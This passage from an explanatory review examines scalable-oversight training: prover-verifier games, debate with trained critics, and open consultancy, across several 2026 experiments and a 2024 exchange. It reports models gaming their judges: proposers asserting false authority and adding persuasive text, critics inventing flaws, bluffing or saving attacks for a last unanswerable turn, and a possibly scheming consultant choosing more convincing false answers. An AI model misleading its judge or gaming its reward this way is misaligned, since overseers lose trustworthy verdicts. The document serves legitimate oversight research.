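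The verifier became harder to fool. When the researchers attacked it with new provers trained only to be sneaky, these provers needed more training steps in later rounds to find a weakness. The verifier's robustness also depended on its size relative to the prover. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing budget withstood all attacks of up to 8,000 steps after the first round, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth and last round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers think the sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

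How much the roles themselves contribute is less clear. In another experiment, the prover had no role and trained only to raise the verifier's score. The verifier still became more robust, but people got no better at judging the solutions, again according to the flawed pilot. These tests do not address whether practising deception in one role affects a model's behaviour elsewhere.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

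Kim and Lee put the suggested division of labour into practice. They train a solver to give correct answers and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that it is easy to check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer of its choice. It is given the correct answer in this role, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

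The faithful role no longer depends on the key. If the solver answers 126 to the library problem, as it did before training, the faithful translator has to argue for 126. Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness, so that the verifier must accept the translation whenever the solver's answer is correct, but the solver need not always be correct. They prove that the verifier and translators form an equilibrium, with the verifier moving first, exactly when the system is complete and sound and the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer. The theorem allows the solver to be wrong, in which case a sound verifier would reject the translation.

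In the theorem, the faithful translator earns more for a more convincing text even if the solver is wrong. The reward used in training is different. It normalises the verifier's scores over four translations of the same solution, and a translation that changes the answer or scores no higher than average earns −2. Above average, a faithful translation earns its normalised score $v'$ if the solver was right and $-v'$ if the solver was wrong, presumably to discourage convincing cases for wrong answers. But with four translations, $v'$ cannot exceed about 1.73. Even the most convincing case for a wrong answer therefore earns more than one that scores below average, and the penalty weakens the incentive to mislead without reversing it. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

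The experiments used Llama 2 7B as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as verifier. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards. The accuracies are for 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game, reproduced | 22.3% |

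The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. This is expected, because its instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer. The 22.3% is a poor measure of the legibility tax because Kim and Lee changed several details of the original method and stopped it after four rounds. They note that the prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may also have hurt its performance. They gave the sneaky prover the correct answer in this version because training was too slow otherwise, so the comparison does not show what difference that information makes.

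Nobody has tested whether people find the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the faithful ones became shorter and better structured, and give the library problem as an example. After eight rounds, the faithful translation has two steps: 42 books went out yesterday, and 3 × 42 = 126 went out today. It then gives the answer 168 but leaves out the addition. The sneaky translation has the same two steps and gives the answer 126.

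## A critic that always argues against the proposed answer

Another rule lets the proposer choose its own answer and rewards the critic when the judge rejects that answer, whether it is right or wrong. This rule doesn't require an answer key, unlike the prover-verifier games, which need one to check whether a solution fits its role. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model under this rule in 2026. Two other groups tried versions of it that year and reached partly different conclusions about how badly a trained critic misleads the judge and whether the critic needs training at all.

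### What honesty costs the critic

Let $r$ be the share of judge votes that accept the solution. The proposer earns $r$ and the critic earns $1 - r$. If six of eight votes accept the solution, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. If the critique changes two of those six votes to rejections, each earns 0.5. The rewards always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward makes it a zero-sum game with the same best strategies.

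The critic earns nothing for agreeing with a correct solution. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a correct solution loses 20% of the votes when the critic objects and 5% when the critic confirms it. Objecting then pays 0.20 and confirming pays 0.05. More generally, call these two shares $b$ and $b_0$, and let $p$ be the probability that the proposer is right. A critic that confirms every correct solution gives up

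$$p\,(b - b_0)$$

per question, compared with one that always objects. With the invented numbers this is 0.075 when the proposer is right half the time and 0.1125 when it is right three quarters of the time. A better proposer therefore gives the critic more occasions to argue against the truth and also makes it more expensive to decline. Honesty costs nothing only if false objections never move the judge, so that $b = b_0$.

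### A policy that outgrows its judge

The model in training, called the policy, was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed frozen. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, and the researchers held out half of them for validation. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

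One policy plays both the proposer and the critic, with a different prompt for each. It reasons in private before every turn, and the judge and the other player see only the text that follows.

| Protocol | Turns before the verdict | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | Solution | Judge |
| AB | Solution, critique | Judge |
| ABA | Solution, critique, rebuttal by the proposer | Judge |
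| Verifiable rewards | Solution | Answer key |

For each training example, the researchers pick one turn at random. The policy writes the earlier turns once, then writes several versions of the chosen turn and continues from each to a verdict. The versions all respond to the same history, as in the branching rollouts of Arnesen and colleagues. Only the chosen turn is used to update the weights. Under AB, about half the training is on solving problems and half on criticising solutions.

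The first three protocols use the answer key only to measure the results. The fourth shows roughly how well the policy could do with a perfect judge.

### Higher accuracy, and a judge that held up

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (A) | 72.6% | 3 |
| Debate (AB) | 74.7% | 4 |
| Verifiable rewards | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and verifiable rewards:

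$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = 0.45.$$

The 45% is a rough figure because the top of the gap, the peak with verifiable rewards, comes from a single run. If the true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same calculation would give about 65%. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than the baseline, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

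After the peak, the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy under debate stayed near its peak for the rest of training. This matters more than the two-point difference at the peak, because someone training on questions without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks and would not know when to stop.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the answer key. Let $w_c$ be how often the judge accepts a correct solution and $w_i$ how often it accepts a wrong one. If $a = p\,w_c + (1-p)\,w_i$ is the share of all solutions that it accepts, then

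$$\text{MCC} = (w_c - w_i)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}}.$$

The paper writes the same quantity in terms of the numbers of right and wrong verdicts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate scores 0. The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in this score during training. The score fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

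The baseline proposer had learned to exploit the judge. It asserted its results with false authority and added text meant to sway the verdict. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The proposer in AB didn't pick up these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

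Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, but the policy exploited the judge faster than in the baseline. On QuALITY, however, most of debate's lead over single consultancy came from letting the judge compare cases for two answers. One of those answers was always correct, whereas two solutions from the same policy can easily both be wrong.

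The proposer also learned more slowly in debate than in the baseline, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. Slower learning could account for some of the delay in judge exploitation, and perhaps for some of the higher peak. Even so, training does not seem to have ended too early for accuracy to fall. When the researchers matched proposers and critics from neighbouring stages of training, the proposer stopped improving about 40% of the way through and the critic about 25%. Accuracy levelled off at about the same point as the proposer and then held.

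### The reward assigns the side

Arnesen and colleagues told each debater which of two answers to defend. Kenton and colleagues describe their critique as a turn "without assigned sides". That is true of the proposer, which can give any answer, so the method needs no answer key to set up a pair of answers. The description is harder to accept for the critic, because the judge decides whether the solution is correct and the critic is rewarded only when the verdict is "incorrect".

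The experiment with two critic prompts supports this reading. Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, misleading the judge counts as a failure. Even under the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, the critic is told to give evidence against the solution but is not told to invent errors. If it finds no mistake, it should point the judge to the part that most needs checking. Training still produced the same adversarial critic from both prompts, because the reward determined which side the critic argued. The prompt affected only how the critic behaved at the start of training.

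The judge's instructions for AB warn that the critic is "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct". The Honest Broker's prompt did not tell it to do this, but it came to behave that way.

One of the published transcripts shows such a critic at work. The problem asks for which values of $x$ the terms $\log_2 x$, $1 + \log_4 x$ and $\log_8 4x$ form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one times a constant. The proposer sets $y = \log_2 x$, reaches $y^2 - 4y - 12 = 0$ and answers $x = 64$ and $x = 1/4$. The critic, still under the Honest Broker prompt's wording about a "single, outcome-changing error", claims that the proposer contradicts itself over the case where the first term is zero. There is no contradiction, and the judge works through the algebra and rejects the objection. (A more arguable objection was available. For $x = 1/4$ the terms are −2, 0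 and 0, and some definitions don't count that as a geometric sequence.)

In another transcript, the same incentive produces a useful critique. The proposer claims to have found the minimum of an expression, but it has evaluated the expression at values the variables cannot take. The critic points this out within its 100-word limit, and the judge rightly rejects the solution. Across the experiment, trained critics either pointed out steps the proposer had actually skipped, which the judge found convincing, or quibbled about the wording of the problem, which earned a few votes but rarely a majority.

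In the runs with prompts to mislead, the prompt and the reward partly conflict. The prompt tells the critic to bring about the wrong verdict, so it should attack correct solutions and defend wrong ones, but the reward favours only the attacks and punishes defending wrong solutions. Early in training, these critics often overlooked blatant errors or conceded to flawed mathematics. Late in training, with the weakened judge, they mostly invented flaws. This is what one would expect if the reward had taught critics to stop defending wrong solutions, which lost votes, and to keep attacking correct ones, although the researchers do not report the two behaviours separately.

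The misleading proposer had less to gain from following its instructions and eventually stopped. Early on, it once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. When both players had misleading prompts, the proposer reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate with the weakened judge, even though the judge's verdicts were worse.

### Paying the critic for the true verdict

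If rewarding the critic when the judge rejects the proposed answer makes it one-sided, researchers could instead reward it when the judge reaches the correct verdict, which requires the answer key. The table shows the critic's reward under each rule if researchers average the judge's votes the same way for both.

| Solution | Votes to accept | Paid for rejection | Paid for the true verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
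| Correct | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Correct | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The rules differ only when the solution is correct. There, a critic paid for the true verdict has to help the proposer.

Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing the proposer and training only the critic. They rewarded one critic, a classifier, when its own assessment of the solution matched the answer key, and it learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions reasonably well on held-out problems. They rewarded another, a persuader, when the judge's verdict matched the key, and it improved only slowly.

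The policy can therefore learn to recognise wrong solutions, but has trouble getting the judge to agree. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes are too noisy to learn from, or that the judge sticks too firmly to its first impression. They also point to the question the judge is asked, which is whether the final answer is correct. A solution can contain an error and still end with the right answer, so even after the critic has shown that a step is wrong, the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which a weak judge is bad at. In the debate that Irving and his colleagues imagined, finding one false step would have been enough to win.

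The two experiments had different opponents and tasks, and the researchers warn against comparing the rewards directly, so the results don't show that rewarding a critic for rejections trains it better. A critic rewarded this way can also raise its reward by fooling the judge about correct solutions, so a faster rise would not show that it had become more useful. The classifier result is more informative because it suggests that the critic's false objections don't come simply from an inability to tell which solutions are right.

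### Word limits and the balance between the players

The debate results depend on a length limit that has little to do with the theory. In preliminary runs, the critic had no limit. Its critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, stated the limit in the prompt and subtracted a penalty that grew with the excess. They did not limit the solution. Training became stable and reached similar accuracy under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic grew more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

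Balance matters because the proposer learns from differences between the rewards of its own solutions. If the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, a correct solution gets 0.4 more expected reward than a wrong one. If the critic gets nearly everything rejected and those rates fall to 3% and 1%, the difference is 0.02, and chance variation in the votes could easily hide it.

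However, 100 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, especially to a judge that most needs the explanation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and state that, with current models and protocols, judge exploitation is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players, which considerably qualifies their positive result. The word limit blocks one way of winning unfairly, which the researchers had to discover by watching training go wrong. They could check their fix against an answer key, which users of debate on harder questions would not have.

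### A weaker judge and a right of reply

To see how much the method depends on the judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and made it answer in fewer than 50 words. The judge could then solve hardly any problems on its own and had to rely on what the players wrote.

With the weakened judge, the baseline deteriorated fastest, AB held up better and ABA held up best, both in the judge's MCC and in the proposer's accuracy. ABA with this judge was almost as accurate as AB with the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, ABA's extra turn had given no advantage. Learning rates are also less likely to explain the difference between AB and ABA, since both are two-player games and were presumably trained at the reduced rate.

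The transcripts are less encouraging than the curves. Under AB, the critic mostly bluffed, for example by claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the weakened judge often believed it. Under ABA, the proposer's rebuttals became accusatory and emphatic, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than under AB. The researchers call this tentatively positive for extra turns, while conceding that neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for. Perhaps the extra turn mainly makes bluffing less effective, since the proposer can tell the judge that it did not misread the problem.

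### A critic that fools the judge while the proposer improves

A team in MATS, a research programme for AI safety, ran a similar experiment at about the same time. The debaters were instances of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, a standard set of competition maths questions. In one version the critic spoke only once, while in the other the proposer replied and the critic then spoke again.

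The proposer's accuracy rose in both versions and ended between the results for a judge without a critic and for verifiable rewards. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh terms, with or without a reason, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version, the critic even learned to agree at first and to attack only in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. (The curves come from one random seed, and the team had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline.)

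A proposer can keep learning even as its judge gets worse. A small calculation, which comes from neither team, shows how. Assume that 75% of solutions are correct.

| | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | What being right is worth | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exploitation | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 80% | 0.43 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 60% | 0.35 |
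| Proposer exploits the judge | 98% | 90% | 0.08 | 76% | 0.18 |

In the second row, the critic persuades the judge to reject both right and wrong solutions more often. Judge accuracy drops by 20 points, but a correct solution still has a 40-point advantage over a wrong one, so the proposer has as much reason to be right as before. In the third row, the proposer has learned to make wrong solutions pass. Judge accuracy is much higher than in the second row, but a correct solution has almost no advantage. Exploitation by the critic is therefore less harmful to the proposer's learning than exploitation by the proposer, until the critic wins almost everything and the advantage has to shrink. It is still harmful if anyone wants to use the judge's verdicts or read the critiques.

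Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results mainly to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this led the MATS team to weaken it by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their own policy had room to improve at both solving and criticising. They also used more capable models and updated all of the policy's weights.

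The MATS team blames the rules of its game, in which the critic never gains from honesty and always has the last word. But both are also true of AB, where the judge's performance held up. So these two features cannot be sufficient, though they may well be necessary.

The length of the critiques seems a better explanation. The MATS critics could use up to 768 tokens per turn, several times as much as Kenton and colleagues allowed, and the DeepMind critics also dominated the game when they had no word limit. The strength of the judge probably matters too. The weakened DeepMind judge fell for bluffs, and when the MATS team replaced Llama with a Qwen judge as strong as the debaters, the same bad habits developed more slowly. If this is right, the critics in the two experiments were much the same, and the results differed because of how much they could write and how easily they could persuade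 the judge. Running the MATS experiment again with a 100-word limit would be a simple way to test this.

### Whether the critic needs training

The scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, questioned whether the critic needs training, since a capable model with the right prompt might expose errors without it. The team used a prompt to fix the critic's side as firmly as a reward could. They told the critic that its only job was to argue that the solution is wrong, and they forbade it to concede.

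The team did not update any weights. It imitated training by best-of-N sampling, for both players separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave each combination of solution $a$ and critique $c$ a score $J(a, c)$, its probability that the solution is correct. A critic that picks the most damaging of $m$ critiques gives solution $a$ the value

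$$V_m(a) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{best of } m}\,[J(a, c)].$$

The proposer then draws $n$ solutions and keeps the one with the highest value. With replacement, the solution ranked $k$th from the bottom among $N$ wins with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

For $N = 50$ and $n = 10$, the best solution in the pool wins about 18% of the time. The method lets the researchers raise $n$ and $m$ independently, and so separate the effect of adding a critic from that of optimising it, but it is expensive. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, one question required about 52,500 calls to the debater and cost about $500.

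The team tested 28 questions from three sources: programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in the formal language Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy, a familiar sign that they were exploiting the judge. Adding an unoptimised critic reversed this. Optimising the critic as well barely changed accuracy on any of the three sources. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

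Results on individual problems differed from the average. On half of the ten programming problems, a more optimised critic did help, because it was more likely to find a concrete input on which the program failed. In the published example, the program uses a formula for how many steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star with $N$ arms of length $M$. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6 steps. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and found nothing wrong, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

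The right number is 5. The walk reaches its first arm in one step. Each return trip through the centre then takes two steps and has an even chance of ending on the other arm, so the walk needs two trips on average, which makes $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$. The strong critique reached the right verdict with a wrong calculation, which Arcadia Alignment does not mention. Selection had favoured a number that contradicted the program. The program was wrong here, but the same selection would favour an arithmetic slip that contradicted a correct program.

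A follow-up analysis posted with the results helps explain why optimising the critic achieved so little. Averaging the scores from extra critiques gives a steadier estimate of how well a solution stands up to criticism, while taking the lowest score gives an adversarial estimate. Averaging had a large effect, but taking the lowest score added little except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. If one solution scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 after three critiques and another scores 0.5 each time, averaging ranks the first higher and taking the lowest score ranks the second higher. Which ranking is right depends on whether the critique that led to the 0.2 identified a real error or was a bluff.

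Kenton and colleagues report nearly the opposite. In their preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, or worse, and they conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. They give few details of these runs, so the conflict may be smaller than it seems. It could arise partly because Arcadia Alignment averaged its unoptimised critic's results over 50 critiques, while in the DeepMind training each solution normally faced only one, which makes the reward much noisier. Arcadia's smaller experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from optimising the critic. Its estimates get less reliable as the critic gets more optimised, and accuracy on two of the three tasks was already close to its ceiling.

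The most serious difference is that best-of-N sampling selects an answer separately for each question, so the proposer cannot carry anything over from one question to the next. A trained proposer can discover a trick on one problem and use it on all the others. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this. Most of the gain in reward on training problems carried over to held-out problems when a judge gave the rewards, but much of it did not when the rewards were verifiable. They suggest that the judge makes the same mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. A frozen critic would also have fixed blind spots, and a proposer in training has thousands of problems on which to find them. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation of its method and plans to compare the method with full training runs.

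## Letting the agent choose its answer

In the 2026 training experiments, the proposers chose their own answers, and a critic then attacked those answers. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a setup without a critic in 2024, which he called open consultancy. A single agent picks an answer and argues for it before a judge. He meant it to replace ordinary consultancy, in which a coin toss decides what the consultant has to defend.

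### The case for open consultancy

In ordinary consultancy, the consultant is told which answer to defend, and its reward is the judge's confidence in that answer. For a new question, a coin toss again assigns the consultant a side, the consultant argues for it, and the judge's verdict is taken as the answer. Open consultancy uses the same reward but lets the consultant pick the side. After training, the side it picks can serve as the answer without consulting the judge.

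Roger thinks that letting the consultant choose its side can work even when it knows more than the judge and might be scheming, meaning that it secretly works against the people who train it. To see why, let $c_T$ be the judge's confidence after the consultant's best case for the true answer, and $c_F$ the judge's confidence after its best case for the false one.

Roger's argument assumes that training works. A consultant loses reward whenever it defends the less convincing side, so enough training should remove the habit, whatever the consultant's goals. The argument also assumes, as debate does, that true answers are easier to defend, so $c_T > c_F$. Together, these premises imply that the trained consultant picks the true answer. Roger adds that ordinary consultancy needs the second premise just as much, because a judge who finds false answers as convincing as true ones can't do better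 than chance there either. If $c_T = c_F$, a scheming consultant can choose the wrong answer without losing reward, while randomly assigned sides would still give the right answer half the time, the same as a coin toss.

Experiments by Kenton and colleagues in 2026 give the first premise some support. A proposer instructed to answer wrongly still learned to answer correctly, with or without a critic. The premise could fail if the model avoids trying its best arguments for one side, so that training never tests how well they work. It also offers no protection where a few bad answers could cause a catastrophe before training corrects them. Roger accepts both problems and points out that debate shares them.

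Roger also objected that the baseline was too weak. Michael and colleagues had doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge would get as much text per round as in a debate, but they still assigned the consultant's answer by coin toss. If the model would have chosen correctly 90% of the time, the coin toss discards most of this knowledge, which makes debate look good by comparison. Roger therefore wanted debate researchers to show that their method beats open consultancy.

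### When the false answer is easier to defend

Suppose the consultant can convince the judge of the true answer 60% of the time and of the false one 70% of the time. A consultant that maximises its reward picks the false answer. The table compares this with the opposite case. (The numbers are invented, and the calculations in this part don't come from Roger.)

| True answer convinces | False answer convinces | Consultant picks | Correct if one trusts its choice | Correct if the judge decides after its choice | Correct if the judge decides after a coin toss |
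|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | True | 100% | 70% | 55% |
| 60% | 70% | False | 0% | 30% | 45% |

With a coin toss, the earlier formula for judge accuracy in consultancy can be written as

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c_T - c_F}{2},$$

so a ten-point difference moves it only five points from chance. Free choice turns the same difference into certainty, in whichever direction it points. The coin toss doesn't really protect anyone from the bad case, though. If one repeated the second consultancy many times with fresh coin tosses and averaged the judge's verdicts, the false answer would win there too, 55 to 45.

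How well free choice works therefore depends on how many questions resemble each row. If nine out of ten resemble the first row, trusting the consultant gives 90% accuracy and the coin toss gives 54%. The judge is misled on the remaining 10%, so asking the judge to check the consultant's answers won't catch most of the mistakes.

Training may also take a while to reach the bad outcome. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the consultant picks the true answer, controlled by a single parameter $\theta$ through $\pi = \sigma(\theta)$. Its expected reward is $\pi c_T + (1-\pi)c_F$, and the gradient is

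$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[\pi c_T + (1-\pi)c_F\big] = \pi(1-\pi)(c_T - c_F).$$

In the second row, this is −0.025 for a consultant that picks at random and −0.009 for one that starts out picking the true answer 90% of the time. A model that starts out giving honest answers seldom tries the alternative, so it learns slowly that the alternative earns a higher reward. A short training run could easily end before the change becomes visible.

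### Not knowing the judge's weaknesses

The consultant can exploit an exception only if it recognises it. Suppose it faces the same mixture of nine ordinary questions and one exception but can't tell which is which. On average, the true answer convinces the judge 69% of the time and the false one 61%, so the consultant's best policy is to pick the true answer every time. Accuracy then rises from 90% to 100%.

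Roger uses this effect to argue that open consultancy can even beat debate. In one of his toy models, the convincingness of each argument contains a lot of noise that the consultant can't predict:

$$c_T \sim N(\epsilon, \sigma), \qquad c_F \sim N(-\epsilon, \sigma), \qquad \epsilon \ll \sigma.$$

Each side gets a score on an open-ended scale, not a probability, and the higher score wins the debate. Because the scores are noisy, the true side wins only about 56% of the time when $\epsilon = 0.1\sigma$. A consultant that has to choose a side before it knows the noise still does best by always choosing the true one. In another model, the judge understands only Spanish quotations, but the consultant doesn't know this. Most debates end in a guess because the decisive passage is in another language. The consultant still does best by always defending the true answer, in case the text is one of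 the few the judge can read.

In a third example, settling a mathematical claim takes a long calculation with an unpredictable result. An agent with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation, because it may well prove the other side right. A consultant that can calculate before choosing its answer doesn't have this problem.

The noise model assumes that an argument is equally convincing with or without the opposing argument next to it, which Roger himself calls somewhat unrealistic. It is also strange to rely on the consultant's ignorance about the judge when training rewards the consultant for learning what convinces the judge. The longer the consultant trains, the more exceptions it should recognise.

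Roger suggested two ways of combining the methods. The first is to train a model to predict who would win a debate and use its prediction as the answer. This averages out the judge's noise but doesn't give people a verdict they can follow. The second is to have debaters argue in front of a judge who also reads an open consultant's reasoning.

### A judge with nothing to compare

Akbir Khan, the first author of the earlier experiments with persuasive debaters, objected to the second premise. He argued that the idea that truth is easier to defend may hold in debate but "has no grounding in consultancy", because a non-expert judge who hears only one side will find it very hard to tell truth from lies. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who read only one of them would accept it.

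Put in numbers, a judge might give 0.9 to each of these arguments when reading it alone. The two confidences add up to 1.8, so nothing forces the judge to prefer one, and the consultant earns the same for both. In a debate the judge's confidences must add up to 1. The comparison might then bring them to, say, 0.8 and 0.2, and honesty would pay. An argument therefore doesn't have a fixed convincingness that one can carry over from consultancy to debate, as Roger's models assume. Khan added that where the false answer is the more convincing one, random sides are clearly better, because a scheming consultant would take every chance to mislead. (His comment prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

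Earlier results on QuALITY support Khan's view of the value of comparison, since most of debate's lead over consultancy there came from letting the judge compare two cases. However, open consultancy only requires $c_T - c_F$ to have the right sign, and its size hardly matters once training is complete. Khan's example shows that the difference can shrink to zero when the judge hears one side, but not that it usually reverses. Still, the gradient above is proportional to the difference, so the consultant learns very little from a tiny advantage for the truth, and a small flaw in the judge is enough to reverse that advantage.

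In his reply, Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, especially on tasks where reasoning before committing doesn't help much, because the interaction between arguments often matters. He considered the point at which this begins an empirical question. He also admitted that he may have overstated the advantage over ordinary consultancy, and changed "always" to "usually" in his claim. But he maintained that one should be able to recognise the kinds of question on which the judge has no useful signal, and avoid using consultancy for those.

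A researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments defended the coin toss on different grounds. It was meant to measure how much information a judge gets from each kind of supervision, not to answer questions in practice. If a consultant is already right 90% of the time, a judge who agrees with everything scores 90% without supervising anything, and this hides the differences between methods. The researcher also argued that free choice isn't specific to consultancy. In proper debate training, the reward for winning would also shape which answer the model gives, and the model would defend that answer against the one next most likely to win. It would then be fairer to compare open consultancy with open debate.

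Roger accepted this and agreed that assigning sides at random is useful for finding out whether debate works at all. The two positions are compatible because a baseline can be good for measuring information and still be a poor guide to which method people should use.

### Choosing without training

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested open versions of both methods on 128 two-option questions drawn from each of nine datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all of which are now old models.

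| Type of task | Datasets | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY, BoolQ, and a version of GPQA with an expert's explanation as the text | The text |
| Closed | MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, PrOntoQA, GPQA | Possibly skill, but no information |
| Multimodal | MMMU, with questions about images | No information |

With assigned sides, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all three types of task. The researchers concede that consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. Against the harder baseline of the judge answering alone, debate improved accuracy on extractive tasks for every judge except Gemma 7B, though giving the judge the text worked better still. On closed tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 ($p = 0.037$), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate.

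To get the open versions, the researchers didn't run anything new. They had already asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to argue for both answers to every question. They now kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer was the one the model gave when asked directly. In each debate they marked the debater with that answer as the "protagonist", as if it had chosen the side. The model's direct answer was right on 88% of extractive, 84% of closed and 71% of multimodal questions. (At first they had accidentally used the judge's direct answers for this step, which made open consultancy look worse. They found the mistake after Roger questioned the results.)

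Marking a protagonist doesn't change any verdict, so open debate has practically the same overall accuracy as ordinary debate. The new information comes from splitting the verdicts by whether the chosen answer was right. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices, and they were very accurate when the consultant was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, they agreed with the protagonist less often. They were somewhat less accurate when it was right, but they noticed its mistakes much more often.

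Overall accuracy doesn't show how much letting the agent choose its answer matters for training. On extractive tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and the weaker judges were more accurate in consultancy. The effect on training is clearer in an example where the agent is right 84% of the time and the judge's figures are invented.

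| | Judge accepts a right choice | Judge accepts a wrong choice | Judge accuracy | What being right is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 92% | 88% | 79% | 0.04 |
| Open debate | 82% | 55% | 76% | 0.27 |

The consultancy judge is more accurate, mostly because it agrees with an agent that is usually right. A judge that always agreed would be 84% accurate. But when used to assign rewards, the consultancy judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the debate judge is almost seven times as good at telling them apart. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own results and warn that a weak judge in consultancy could reinforce the consultant's mistakes.

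Judges rejected false answers less often when the consultant had chosen them than when the researchers had assigned them. Part of this difference may come from the questions. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a question a strong consultant gets wrong is harder than average, so the judge is likely to get it wrong too. A fair estimate of the incentive's effect would compare how the judge responds to the true and the false answer on the same question.

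A more basic limit is that no agent in this study chose an answer in order to win. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered directly, without a judge to convince, and the researchers treated that answer as its choice. The method therefore shows how judges react to sincere mistakes, but not whether training would lead the model to give up an answer it believes for one that a judge is easier to convince of. Roger was interested in this second problem and noted that studying it probably requires actual training. The theoretical guarantees for debate also apply only to agents that have finished training. In addition, the models in the study had already gone through RLHF that rewards honesty, among other things, which may have made them worse at defending false answers.

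One could get a little closer without training by sampling eight arguments for each side and submitting the one the judge finds most convincing. Roger considered this but pointed out that it gives the consultant perfect knowledge of the judge, which removes the benefit of the consultant not knowing the judge's weaknesses.

Even then, a model's guess about what will convince the judge can be wrong. The untrained models that Carro and colleagues tested tended to take the side that suited the description of the judge, in both consultancy and debate. But the judge was told to be objective and didn't play the character described. Since the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, they probably picked the side they were worse at defending.

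### A critic that may agree

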